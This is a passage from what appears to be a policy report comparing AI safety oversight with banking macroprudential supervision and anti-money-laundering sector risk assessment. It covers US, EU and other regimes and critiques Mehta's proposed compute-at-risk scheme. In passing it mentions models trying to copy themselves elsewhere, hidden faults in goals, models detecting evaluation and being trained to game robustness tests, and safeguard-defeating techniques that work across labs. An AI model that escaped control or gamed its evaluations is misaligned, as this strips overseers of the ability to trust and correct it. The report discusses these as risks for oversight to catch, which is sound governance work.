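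The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to give its auditor's findings to the government, so their main reader may be the company's own board.

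The accord covers only the companies that sign it. These include Nvidia, which supplies chips to much of the industry and which a law aimed at frontier developers might miss. Microsoft and Amazon are not covered, although both host other companies' models. Six audits would not show how far the signatories depend on Microsoft and Amazon unless each auditor happened to ask and somebody compared the answers.

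The task force has separately taken one step towards a view of the whole industry. At its first official meeting in October, it agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report will evaluate AI risk in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity and dual-use applications, and in the control and accountability of models. The task force has 120 days for its work, so it is due to finish in about mid-February 2027. A report on critical infrastructure could well examine what many organisations have in common. But it would describe the risks at one moment, and the council is an advisory body that cannot order companies to open their records.

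The administration also reviews frontier models under a framework that it had not published by September 2026. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate frontier AI, wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for the framework's release in September. Blocking releases could be the strongest federal control over AI now in use. While the criteria remain secret, outsiders cannot judge whether officials consider each model alone or also consider what other companies have released.

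### Proposals for a federal law

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the August document, sets out in detail a statute to replace these arrangements. It would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and has also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The hybrid trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss requires only one of these conditions, so, unlike ARI's, it would cover a company that spent heavily on training but had no model that large. The regulator in ARI's proposal would review the compute threshold at fixed intervals.

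The blueprint comes much closer to bank supervision than the state laws do. A standing team of federal examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's, would study each developer's safety practices while other officials tested its models. The examiners would check whether the company followed its framework and, unlike the Illinois auditor, whether the framework met minimum federal standards. Companies would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use for 72 hours, but would need to ask a court to extend the halt.

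ARI would also have the government publish an annual aggregate report and use the combined findings of its examinations when revising the minimum standards. If examiners found the same weakness at three companies, the government could write a rule addressing it for all companies. This would use information from across the industry, but it works best for faults that companies share and can each correct. It would not necessarily reveal that hospitals in several states relied on the same model, because the examiners would be studying developers, not their customers' customers.

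Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published their own blueprint, and Congress is considering several measures. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The dispute was about firm-level supervision, specifically how much power officials should have over a developer's model.

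### Evaluators inside the companies

While legislators debate, two developers have agreed to give outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of the evaluator METR had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

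These evaluators probably see more of a frontier developer's daily work than any state official does. METR works inside both companies, so it is unusually well placed to spot problems they share. But neither arrangement appears to give METR or anyone else the job of combining what the evaluators learn. Confidentiality would make that job awkward, because the details most useful for a comparison are often the ones a company least wants a competitor to see. A government supervisor could compare the two companies without showing either one the other's material.

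### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a term from sector-level supervision, "systemic risk", but defines it differently. Under Article 3, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

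Schwab and colleagues compare this with the meaning in finance. The Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, uses the term for the danger that damage to some or all of the financial system will interrupt the services it provides, with potentially serious harm to the rest of the economy. The cause may be many apparently sound banks doing the same thing at once. In the Act, the damage can also extend across society, but it must come from what a very capable model can do.

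Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of any such model to test it, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks at EU level. The provider must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Separate rules cover companies that modify someone else's model.

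In Article 55, "at the level of the EU" describes how far the harm could spread, but each provider has to assess only its own models. For example, a group of hospitals might use one provider's model and keep another's as a backup. Each provider could correctly conclude that an outage of its own model would do little harm, because the hospitals could switch. If both models run in the same data centre, though, the hospitals could lose both at once. The AI Office could ask both companies where their models run and compare the answers, but Article 55 requires only the separate assessments.

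Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers amount to full supervision of individual firms. Much of the detail about which risks to assess, from major accidents to loss of control, is in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it.

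### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar duties in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. By 30 July 2026 they had recorded the provisions of 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. One category covers duties to assess the risk of general-purpose AI "at the system, sector or society level", above the level of any single use, decision or affected person. These duties count only if the risk could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or disrupt a sector. Dependence on a few model or computing providers qualifies if it could seriously damage the economy and arises from the AI systems themselves, and if the provision names someone to keep it under review.

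Sixteen of the twenty have at least one such provision. The paper's table of domestic rules shows only fifteen, and the sixteenth is probably Germany, which has none of its own but is subject to the EU's. Only South Korea, Brazil, the EU and Australia have put a duty of this kind into binding law, and only the EU's and South Korea's laws apply to model developers across the economy. Brazil's rules cover synthetic material in election campaigns and the courts' own use of AI, while Australia's apply to suppliers of internet services.

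The category that includes sixteen of the twenty is based on the size of the risk, not on how much of the industry the assessor examines. A developer that must consider whether its own model could disrupt a sector counts the same as an authority that studies every developer, so the figure does not show wide support for sector-level supervision.

The provisions that fall on public authorities are closer to the second case. They make up 46% of the total, and the United Kingdom has about a third of them. Many are risk registers, coordination centres or plans for future regulators to monitor AI, and none requires an assessment before a model's release. In 2024 the UK's competition authority committed to monitoring partnerships between AI companies to understand how the market for AI models is structured. A 2026 framework in Taiwan gives sector authorities a standing mandate to classify AI risks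 across fifteen domains. These two measures cover more than a single firm, but they are not binding law.

An authority that wanted to combine companies' own assessments into a wider picture would often struggle to get them. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions require the assessor to share the result with a named authority, and 65% expressly do not. This matters little when the assessor is itself an authority, but when a developer or deployer does the assessment, the findings can stay inside the company.

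The table compares the main regimes, with "sector" meaning the AI industry.

| Regime | What triggers coverage? | Does anyone have to assess the sector as a whole? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | No, but officials must publish combined incident figures each year |
| New York and Illinois laws | The same thresholds | No, though the yearly report can cover wider safety matters |
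| White House Accord | A company's signature | No; the task force has separately commissioned a single report |
| ARI's proposed federal law | A model of at least 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year in training costs | No, but the government would publish a yearly aggregate report |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer's agreement | No |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | No; each provider assesses its own models |
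| UK competition authority's monitoring | None; the authority watches the market | Only its structure, and without a binding duty |

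## The case for sector-level supervision, drawn from banking

The AI regimes now in force rest largely on an assumption that bank regulators used to make, that a sector is safe if each firm in it manages its own risks. In September 2000 Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), told an international conference of banking supervisors why he disagreed with the maxim that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound" (Crockett, 2000, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*). He thought supervisors who followed it could attempt too much, because the occasional failure of one bank does the economy little harm and trying to prevent every failure shields bad banks from the market. They could still achieve too little, because banks may protect themselves in ways that hurt each other.

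### Prudent banks in an unsafe system

Crockett separated two aims of supervision. The microprudential aim is to make individual banks less likely to fail, mainly to protect their depositors. The macroprudential aim is to limit the cost to the economy when a large part of the financial system gets into trouble. He compared the system to a portfolio in which each bank is one security. A microprudential supervisor gives each security equal and separate attention, while a macroprudential supervisor cares how the whole portfolio performs, and so has to know which banks are big enough to affect it and which are likely to lose money at the same time.

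His examples included banks that cut their holdings as prices fall, which can go wrong when many banks do it together. Suppose a bank has €100 of assets, funded by €90 of borrowing and €10 of capital, and its capital must equal at least 10% of its assets. If the assets lose 2% of their value, the bank has €8 of capital against €98 of assets. It can get back to 10% by selling €18 of assets and using the money to repay debt. This works if no other bank is selling, but if all banks hold similar assets and sell at once, the price might drop by another 3%.

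| | Assets | Capital | Capital as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | €100 | €10 | 10% |
| After prices fall by 2% | €98 | €8 | 8.2% |
| If one bank alone sells €18 | €80 | €8 | 10% |
| If all banks sell and prices fall by a further 3% | €77.60 | €5.60 | 7.2% |

In the last row, each bank is weaker than before it sold anything, even generously assuming it sold at the old price. It would now need to sell another €21.60. An examiner at any one of these banks would probably have approved of the first sale.

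*Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation* (Borio, 2003) contrasts two views of risk. Microprudential supervisors treat risk as coming from outside the banks, while macroprudential supervisors think banks partly create it by how they respond to each other. On the macroprudential view, the soundness of every bank is neither necessary nor sufficient for the soundness of the system. Borio would therefore have officials set standards from the top down, first deciding how large a loss the whole system can be allowed to suffer, then setting each bank's requirements according to how much it adds to that loss.

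These orders still go to individual banks. Crockett stressed that the two approaches differ much more in their aims and their view of how trouble starts than in their instruments, and a capital requirement can serve either. A sector-level supervisor of AI could use the same powers as a firm-level one, such as delaying a model's release, but for reasons that no one could find in a single company's records.

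Adding up every company's figures would not reveal them either, as with the ten hospitals. The BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) similarly criticized the International Monetary Fund's indicators of financial soundness as "micro data grossed up to macroprudential dimensions". Those indicators showed neither how risks were distributed nor how market participants would affect one another. The yearly incident totals that California, New York and Illinois will publish may have the same weakness, because a total of twelve incidents could mean twelve unrelated faults or a single fault at twelve companies.

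In 2006, Malcolm Knight, Crockett's successor at the BIS, reported that supervisors were paying more attention to the whole system but still faced analytical, institutional and political hurdles (*Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*). The financial crisis began the next year. In *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) blamed it partly on the belief that the system is safe if each bank is safe. They rejected the popular proposal to extend existing rules to more firms, because highly regulated banks in regulated countries had been central to the crisis. Information was also fragmented, and Danielsson and Uthemann recall that in 2008 nobody had an overview of the whole market for structured credit, the securities that banks made out of bundles of loans.

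### Scoring the banks whose failure would do most harm

In a later paper, Borio distinguishes between how risk is spread across firms at one moment and how it builds up over time. Macroprudential regulation deals with both and has a tool for each.

For the spread across firms, the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on standards for their own countries to apply, scores the world's largest banks every year. The Basel Committee's *Scope and definitions* sets out five categories, each worth 20% of the score:

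- size;
- activity outside the bank's home country;
- interconnectedness, which covers what the bank owes to other financial firms and what they owe to it;
- substitutability, or how hard it would be for others to take over services such as payments;
- complexity, which includes derivatives and assets that are hard to value.

Officials score these categories using thirteen indicators. For each indicator, they divide the bank's figure by the total for all banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300. The bank's overall score is the average of its five category scores. Any bank that scores above 130 counts as globally systemic and must hold extra capital, and the requirement rises with every further 100 points.

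A hypothetical bank scores 300 for size, 250 for foreign activity, 200 for interconnectedness, 900 for substitutability and 150 for complexity. The average is 360, which would put it on the third step. But the Committee found in 2013 that substitutability had more influence than it intended and capped that category at 500. With the cap, the bank's average is 280, which puts it on the second step.

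The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely that failure is. Supervisors can override it in rare cases, but a home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower its own bank's requirement than to raise it. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes the totals and the individual banks' figures, so outsiders can check the arithmetic.

The Committee notes that because every score is a share of a total, correcting one bank's figures changes the scores of all the others. For the same reason, if every bank doubled in size, no score would change, although the system might be far more dangerous. Supervisors therefore need a different instrument for risk that grows across the whole system.

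### A buffer that grows with lending

Crockett pointed out that the usual measures show the least risk near the top of a boom, when asset prices are high and few borrowers default. But risk is building up then, and it does its damage in the recession that follows. He wanted banks to strengthen their defences in good times. Brunnermeier and colleagues wanted rules to require this as far as possible, because supervisors with discretion rarely use it to end a popular boom. This is a problem for proposals to give AI supervisors wide discretion.

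The countercyclical capital buffer, which the Basel Committee introduced in 2010, is a compromise between rule and discretion. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) tells officials to begin with all credit to households and non-financial companies as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP). They then subtract the long-term trend of that percentage. The difference is the credit-to-GDP gap. If it is 2 percentage points or less, the guide recommends no buffer. At 10 points or more, it recommends the usual maximum, which is 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets, with riskier ones counted more heavily). Between the two thresholds, the buffer rises in a straight line:

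buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ (10 − 2)

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8, or 1.25%, which is the Committee's example. A bank with €200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €2.5 billion of capital. The buffer applies to all banks that lend in the country, whether or not they caused the boom, because all of them could suffer when it ends.

The Committee chose this gap after comparing it with other possible warning signs, including bank profits, bank losses and the interest that companies pay on their bonds. The thresholds of 2 and 10 come from the record of past banking crises. The guide can still mislead. If credit is at its trend of 150% of GDP and the economy shrinks by 4%, the ratio rises to about 156%. If the trend barely moves, the guide then goes from zero to about 1.3%, although nobody has lent any more. The Committee therefore asks officials to use the figure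 as a starting point, apply their own judgement and explain the result. A later defence of the measure, *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, concedes that many criticisms have merit but finds the gap a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

Officials normally announce an increase in the buffer up to 12 months ahead, while a cut takes effect at once, according to the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) reviewed 33 countries and found that the first widespread cuts in a downturn came with Covid-19. This is evidence that authorities will release the buffer when they need to, but it is little help in judging whether the guide can predict a crisis, since a virus caused this one. Some authorities now keep the buffer above zero in ordinary times, according to A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on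 Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024), which would give them something to release if the next shock also came without a credit boom.

### From "technoprudentialism" to a worked-out scheme

In August 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, proposed a similar mandate for AI in *The AI power paradox*, calling it "technoprudentialism". International bodies would identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to global stability without stifling innovation, much as the BIS and the International Monetary Fund do for finance. They wanted at least three overlapping regimes to establish the facts about AI's risks, prevent an arms race between governments, and manage the technology's disruptive effects. AI companies would attend the summits and sign the agreements alongside states.

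They borrowed the mandate from finance but did not work out what an official would measure or when a company would have to slow down. They were also optimistic about the institutions. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a one-page summary from Bremmer's consultancy, Eurasia Group, describes macroprudential governance as largely above normal politics and expresses the hope that AI governance could be too. But Basel standards take effect in a country only when it adopts them, and governments that see AI as a contest for power have a strong reason not to adopt similar standards for AI.

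Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper for a machine-learning conference in July 2026, proposes the missing mechanism but reports no experiments. Like the supporters of dedicated supervision, Mehta wants oversight to begin before release. The scheme applies to frontier models that developers use inside their own laboratories for research, testing and production, and leaves products already on sale for a possible second phase. The "sector" is therefore the AI industry, and the scheme covers only a small part of its activity. It would not cover ten hospitals that had all bought the same model.

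Mehta takes six mechanisms from bank regulation and looks for something in AI that could do the same job.

| In banking | Mehta's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing, auditing and restrictions for riskier models |
| Stricter rules for globally systemic banks | Stricter rules for "systemically important AI institutions" |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge |
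| Standard public disclosures | Published figures on compute, safety tests and incidents |
| "Living wills", plans for closing a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
| Technical staff at central banks | Machine-learning experts inside the regulator |

### Getting a warning to the people who can act on it

The first half of the scheme addresses the risk that a laboratory discovers something dangerous and nobody who could respond hears of it in time. Better testing would not solve this problem. Mehta adapts a 2024 design by the Federation of American Scientists in which "finders" report to a coordinator, who alerts "defenders".

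Finders include the developers' own test teams, outside testers, independent researchers and government evaluators. They would report four kinds of discovery: capabilities that could help with cyberattacks, weapons or mass persuasion; signs that a model is escaping control, such as attempts to copy itself elsewhere; security failures, such as the theft of a model; and hidden faults in a model's goals or training. Each report would cover where the developer is using the model, the evidence, the state of its security and the three risk measures described below, but would leave out trade secrets.

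The coordinator, a government office, would rank the reports by how much damage the model could do, whether anyone has confirmed the problem and whether other laboratories have reported something similar. It would pass each one to one of four standing groups, which deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. These groups would contain officials, outside experts and rotating laboratory staff, who would withdraw from cases that involved their employers. Each group would agree on its first steps in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network, so that nobody had to decide in an emergency who should take them.

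Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, could receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could assess them. Neither body has the power to demand the reports, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot and become compulsory only if Congress passed a law.

### Three measures for each model

The second half of the scheme sets how much caution a model requires. The first measure, effective compute-at-risk (ECAR), estimates how much harm a misaligned model could do, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend:

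ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 for none to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, scaled so that the most widely deployed model has a reach of 1. A powerful but completely isolated model would have zero reach and therefore zero ECAR. Mehta avoids this by setting a minimum reach for very capable models, since a developer can quickly connect one to other systems.

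The second measure, cumulative red-team hours (CRTH), counts the time that testers have spent attacking the model. Each tester's hours are multiplied by two weights before they go into the total:

CRTH = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access

The maximum score for independence is 1. Access is 1.0 for a tester who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for one who can retrain it, 0.4 for one who can send it large numbers of requests and 0.2 for an ordinary user. The third measure, the alignment robustness score (ARS), is a rating from 0 to 1 of how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts, in unfamiliar conditions and on long tasks.

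Mehta applies all three to an imaginary "Model X", which about 400 researchers use inside one laboratory. It took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its autonomy is about 0.70, but the laboratory has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so the true figure could be from 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is about 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because it writes code that other systems use. The best estimate of its ECAR is 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15, or 3.15 × 10²⁵. The scheme instead uses the top of each range, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵.

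The testing looks thorough until the weights come in:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A model in the strictest tier needs 1,000 weighted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and a score of 0.62, so the laboratory would have to restrict the model's network connections, stop it from writing to the shared code until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

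All these thresholds are illustrative, but the example still allows some checks on the design. Partial disclosure only partly explains why Model X is in the strictest tier, contrary to what Mehta says. If the laboratory disclosed everything about the model's tools and its autonomy turned out to be exactly 0.70, the upper estimate would be 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.25, or 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is still above that tier's threshold. To leave the tier, the laboratory would also have to resolve the uncertainty about the model's reach.

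The testing threshold is easier to meet than it looks. A laboratory could reach 1,000 weighted hours without any outside testers by using about 3,330 hours of its own staff's time, or roughly two people for a year. A separate minimum for hours worked by independent testers would prevent that.

The most serious weakness is the reliance on compute. If Model X had taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and were otherwise identical, its upper estimate would be 1.9 × 10²⁵, well below the strictest tier. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models also took less than 10²⁶ operations. The word "effective" usually means the figure has been adjusted for better training methods, which would help, but Mehta does not explain how to make the adjustment.

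### Measuring the industry as a whole

So far, everything in the scheme could be the work of a firm-level supervisor. Three further parts deal with the industry.

One proposal is a list of systemically important AI institutions. It would cover laboratories whose capabilities, share of computing power or role in other companies' products would make their failure dangerous to everyone else, and could include major compute providers. Requirements would grow with a laboratory's total footprint, regardless of any one model's properties. Mehta gives no equivalent of the thirteen indicators or the cutoff of 130 used for banks, so officials would have to devise them. A spending trigger like Ball and Ramakrishnan's might well produce much the same list with less work.

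The capability surge index is the counterpart of the credit-to-GDP gap. It tracks how fast the listed laboratories' combined ECAR is rising over a period of weeks to a few quarters, along with scores on standard tests of AI agents and any new dangerous capabilities. When the index rises quickly, the coordinator would have to decide publicly, with reasons, whether to tighten the controls on all the listed laboratories. The controls would relax when progress slows. Mehta thinks rules that visibly loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government.

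The main ingredient is flawed because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading model of the day. If every laboratory's models became twice as autonomous, their scores for A would stay the same, and the combined ECAR would rise only if compute did. The bank score likewise stays the same when all banks double in size, but here the flaw undermines the measure that is supposed to detect a general surge. Officials would have to rely mostly on the agent tests and the reports of dangerous capabilities to detect one. They could also correct the flaw by measuring autonomy against a fixed standard.

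Sector-level supervision is most distinctive in monitoring the channels through which trouble at one laboratory could reach another. Mehta lists shared model designs, saved copies of models, cloud and compute providers, safety tests, agent software, and outside tools, as well as overlapping training data and staff who move between companies. An alert would go out if, for example, the same technique for defeating safeguards worked at two laboratories within one reporting period, or if several laboratories crossed a danger threshold at about the same time.

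One of these channels is the closest AI parallel to the prudent bank that sells. A laboratory that adopts the best available safety test is acting responsibly. But if every laboratory adopts it, a model fault that the test cannot detect will get past all of them at once, and each laboratory's supervisor will see only a company that follows best practice.

Mehta concedes that nobody can yet measure these connections. Banks had been reporting to regulators for decades before anyone could score how interconnected they were. But the simplest version of the alert requires no new science, because it only needs someone to receive reports from several laboratories in a common format and notice when two of them describe the same thing.

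### Where AI differs from banking

An auditor can check a bank's capital because assets must equal debts plus capital. No such identity exists for AI capability, and there is no market where trading partners continually reprice a laboratory's risk, as lenders do when they charge a shaky bank more. Mehta raises both points, along with the harshest objection to the scheme, that its measures are estimates built on estimates. Officials could end up with ratios and tiers that look rigorous but give false reassurance.

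The reply is that bank regulators also rely on imperfect estimates, such as risk-weighted assets, and that a pilot would first test whether the new measures are any good. This is reasonable for a pilot, but it does not yet justify using the measures to restrict anyone. The Basel Committee could set its thresholds by looking back at many banking crises, whereas AI has no comparable record. Even the banking data were scarce, because a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, as Danielsson and Uthemann note, and each crisis differs from the last in important ways.

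Companies would also try to improve their scores without becoming safer. Banks did this by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor under the results, so that a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of the figure produced by the standard method. Mehta would have officials publish standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, make laboratories disclose both their own figure and the standard one, and let outside auditors check the figures. That would expose the crudest manipulation. A laboratory could still train its models specifically to do well on the robustness tests, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

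Banking supervisors also have more time to act. Lending booms last for years, so officials can meet every quarter and give banks 12 months' notice of a higher buffer, whereas AI capabilities can change within weeks. Mehta therefore proposes that ordinary requirements follow recent trends, but that controls tighten immediately if a model crosses a danger threshold announced in advance. Giving notice could itself be harmful. A bank that expects a higher buffer raises capital, but a laboratory that expects stricter controls may hurry to finish its next model first or hide its progress. Mehta hopes that gradual, predictable steps would weaken this incentive.

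If banks' buffers fail, a central bank can lend to solvent banks until the panic ends. Nobody could do the equivalent for a misaligned AI system that had spread. Mehta offers no substitute and rightly concludes that prevention matters more, but the lack of a substitute also means that mistakes in the untested measures would do more harm.

Reed and colleagues have a different doubt. They point out that macroprudential tools deal with human failures, whereas AI agents may fail through their interactions with each other. They also claim that when people act alike it is always intentional, which goes too far, because banks that sell together in a falling market don't intend to act alike. But the general warning is sound, because a supervisor who watches only the links that mattered in banking could miss those that matter between agents.

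The last objections concern the coordinator's power. The industry might capture it, so Mehta would require disclosure of private meetings in addition to the usual waiting periods. The government might also abuse it. An office that knows every leading laboratory's capabilities and weak points could pass that information to the intelligence services, demand secret access to models or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. A later government could misuse even an office that began as a harmless voluntary pilot. Mehta would limit by law what officials may do with the reports, keep model weights and users' data out of them, allow appeals to the courts, and make the arrangement expire unless legislators renew it. Mehta says these measures would reduce the danger but not remove it.

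Most of the technical objections to the scheme concern its formulas rather than its coordinator. A coordinator can notice a common fault by comparing reports from several laboratories, without a balance sheet, market price or estimate of compute-at-risk. It does need protection against abuse, and needs more of it as it gathers more information.

### A slowdown agreed among competitors

Developers could try to agree on a way to slow the whole industry without a public authority, such as the common limits that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026. Each laboratory has a reason to want such an agreement, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. But American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back better products may look much like an agreement to restrict supply.

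On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on roughly this ground. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that the leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. The subscribers may struggle to prove their case, because companies that separately reach the same opinion have not made an agreement. A signed commitment to common limits would give the subscribers much better evidence.

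A law that let officials tighten controls on all large laboratories might avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying an order and would not need a promise from its competitors.

Mehta's scheme would not have this advantage at first, because the pilot is voluntary and Mehta wants developers to help set the thresholds. Companies that met to agree on limits to their own progress could face the same accusation even if an official attended. They might ask for an exemption, but most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal one. They did welcome guidance from regulators.

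Customers would wait just as long for a better model under a public brake as under a private one. But legislators would have decided that the delay was worth it, and a company that thought an order unjustified could challenge it in court.

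## Sector risk assessment in anti-money-laundering and how it could be applied to AI

Money laundering makes criminal earnings look legal. Governments try to stop it by requiring banks, casinos, estate agents, lawyers and other businesses to check their customers and report suspicious transactions. Officials cannot inspect every business closely, so they rate the risk in whole sectors and use the ratings to decide where to look hardest. An AI supervisor would also have too many organisations to inspect closely once its work extended beyond a few large developers to the companies that host models and the hospitals and power companies that use them.

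Mehta's scheme needs three measures for each model, whereas a sector risk assessment can start with rough ratings of a few groups. Governments have found even these hard to get right.

### From the whole country to a single firm

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Its *Guidance on Risk-Based Supervision* (2021) describes risk assessment at several levels. A national assessment combines what supervisors, police, customs officers and intelligence agencies know about the country's main risks. Supervisors then assess each sector, meaning a line of business such as banking or casinos. They may divide a sector into sub-sectors, for example by separating retail banks from private banks, which have different customers and products. Finally, they assess individual firms.

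Risk assessments of a country, its sectors and individual firms should inform one another. Singapore's national assessment listed corruption, the abuse of companies and laundering through trade as key risks for financial institutions, and the financial supervisor used the list to decide what information to collect from each firm. Inspectors who find the same weakness at many firms may have grounds to raise the sector's risk rating, and the next national assessment should take this into account. Supervisors also need to know how their sector compares with others, or they may spend a great deal of effort on a risk that matters to them but not to the country.

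Assessors look at threat, vulnerability and consequence. A threat is a person, group or activity that could cause harm. A vulnerability is something the threat can exploit, and the consequence is the harm that follows. For a currency exchange, the threat might be drug dealers with a lot of cash, and the vulnerability might be that the exchange takes cash from strangers. The consequence is that the dealers can spend their profits and stay in business.

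Inherent risk is a firm's risk before its safeguards are taken into account. It depends on the firm's type of business, its customers, the countries it deals with, its products and how it delivers them. Supervisors then judge the safeguards, including whether the board takes them seriously, because in many of the largest recent failures senior managers either knew what was happening or failed to check. Residual risk is what remains after the safeguards are taken into account.

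A private bank with many foreign clients may have high inherent risk but moderate residual risk because it checks those clients carefully. A village savings bank with poor checks may still be low-risk if it offers little that launderers want. High inherent risk calls for close attention from supervisors even when a firm's safeguards look good, and residual risk helps them decide which firms to examine first and how thoroughly. FATF does not want supervisors to rely on scores alone, or to accept a firm's own assessment without forming an independent view.

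The most intensive supervision uses resident inspectors, which many of the largest American financial institutions have. Where many firms share a problem, supervisors can run a thematic inspection, similar to the horizontal examinations of banks. For low-risk groups, they can inspect less often, test a sample, or wait for a warning such as a whistle-blower's report. FATF opposes exempting any group from inspection entirely, and suggests that a few random visits each year would keep every firm alert.

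### Why firm assessments do not add up to a sector assessment

FATF states that adding up the assessments of individual firms is not the same as assessing their sector, although it can help supervisors find common risks. The guidance does not explain this distinction at length, but there are at least three good reasons for it.

Supervisors often don't know who is in the sector. When one jurisdiction began to regulate businesses that deal in virtual assets such as cryptocurrency, its supervisor expected about 50 to register, and about 350 did. A sector total based on the supervisor's estimate would have left out about 300 businesses. An AI supervisor would probably have the same difficulty identifying model hosts, and more difficulty identifying deployers.

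Ratings also give little information about volume. Suppose that 0.1% of the €1 trillion passing through a large bank is criminal money, compared with 10% of the €10 million passing through a currency exchange. Each euro at the exchange is 100 times as likely to be criminal, but €1 billion of criminal money passes through the bank and only €1 million through the exchange. An average of the two firms' ratings would not show this difference in volume.

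The third reason is that criminals move between sectors. Ferwerda and Reuter (2022), in *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks*, compare money laundering to a river in flood. If one town builds higher levees, the water may do more damage in the next town. Similarly, if banks improve their checks, launderers may turn to currency exchanges. Every bank's assessor would correctly record an improvement, but the country might have as much money laundering as before.

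### An illustrative assessment of AI

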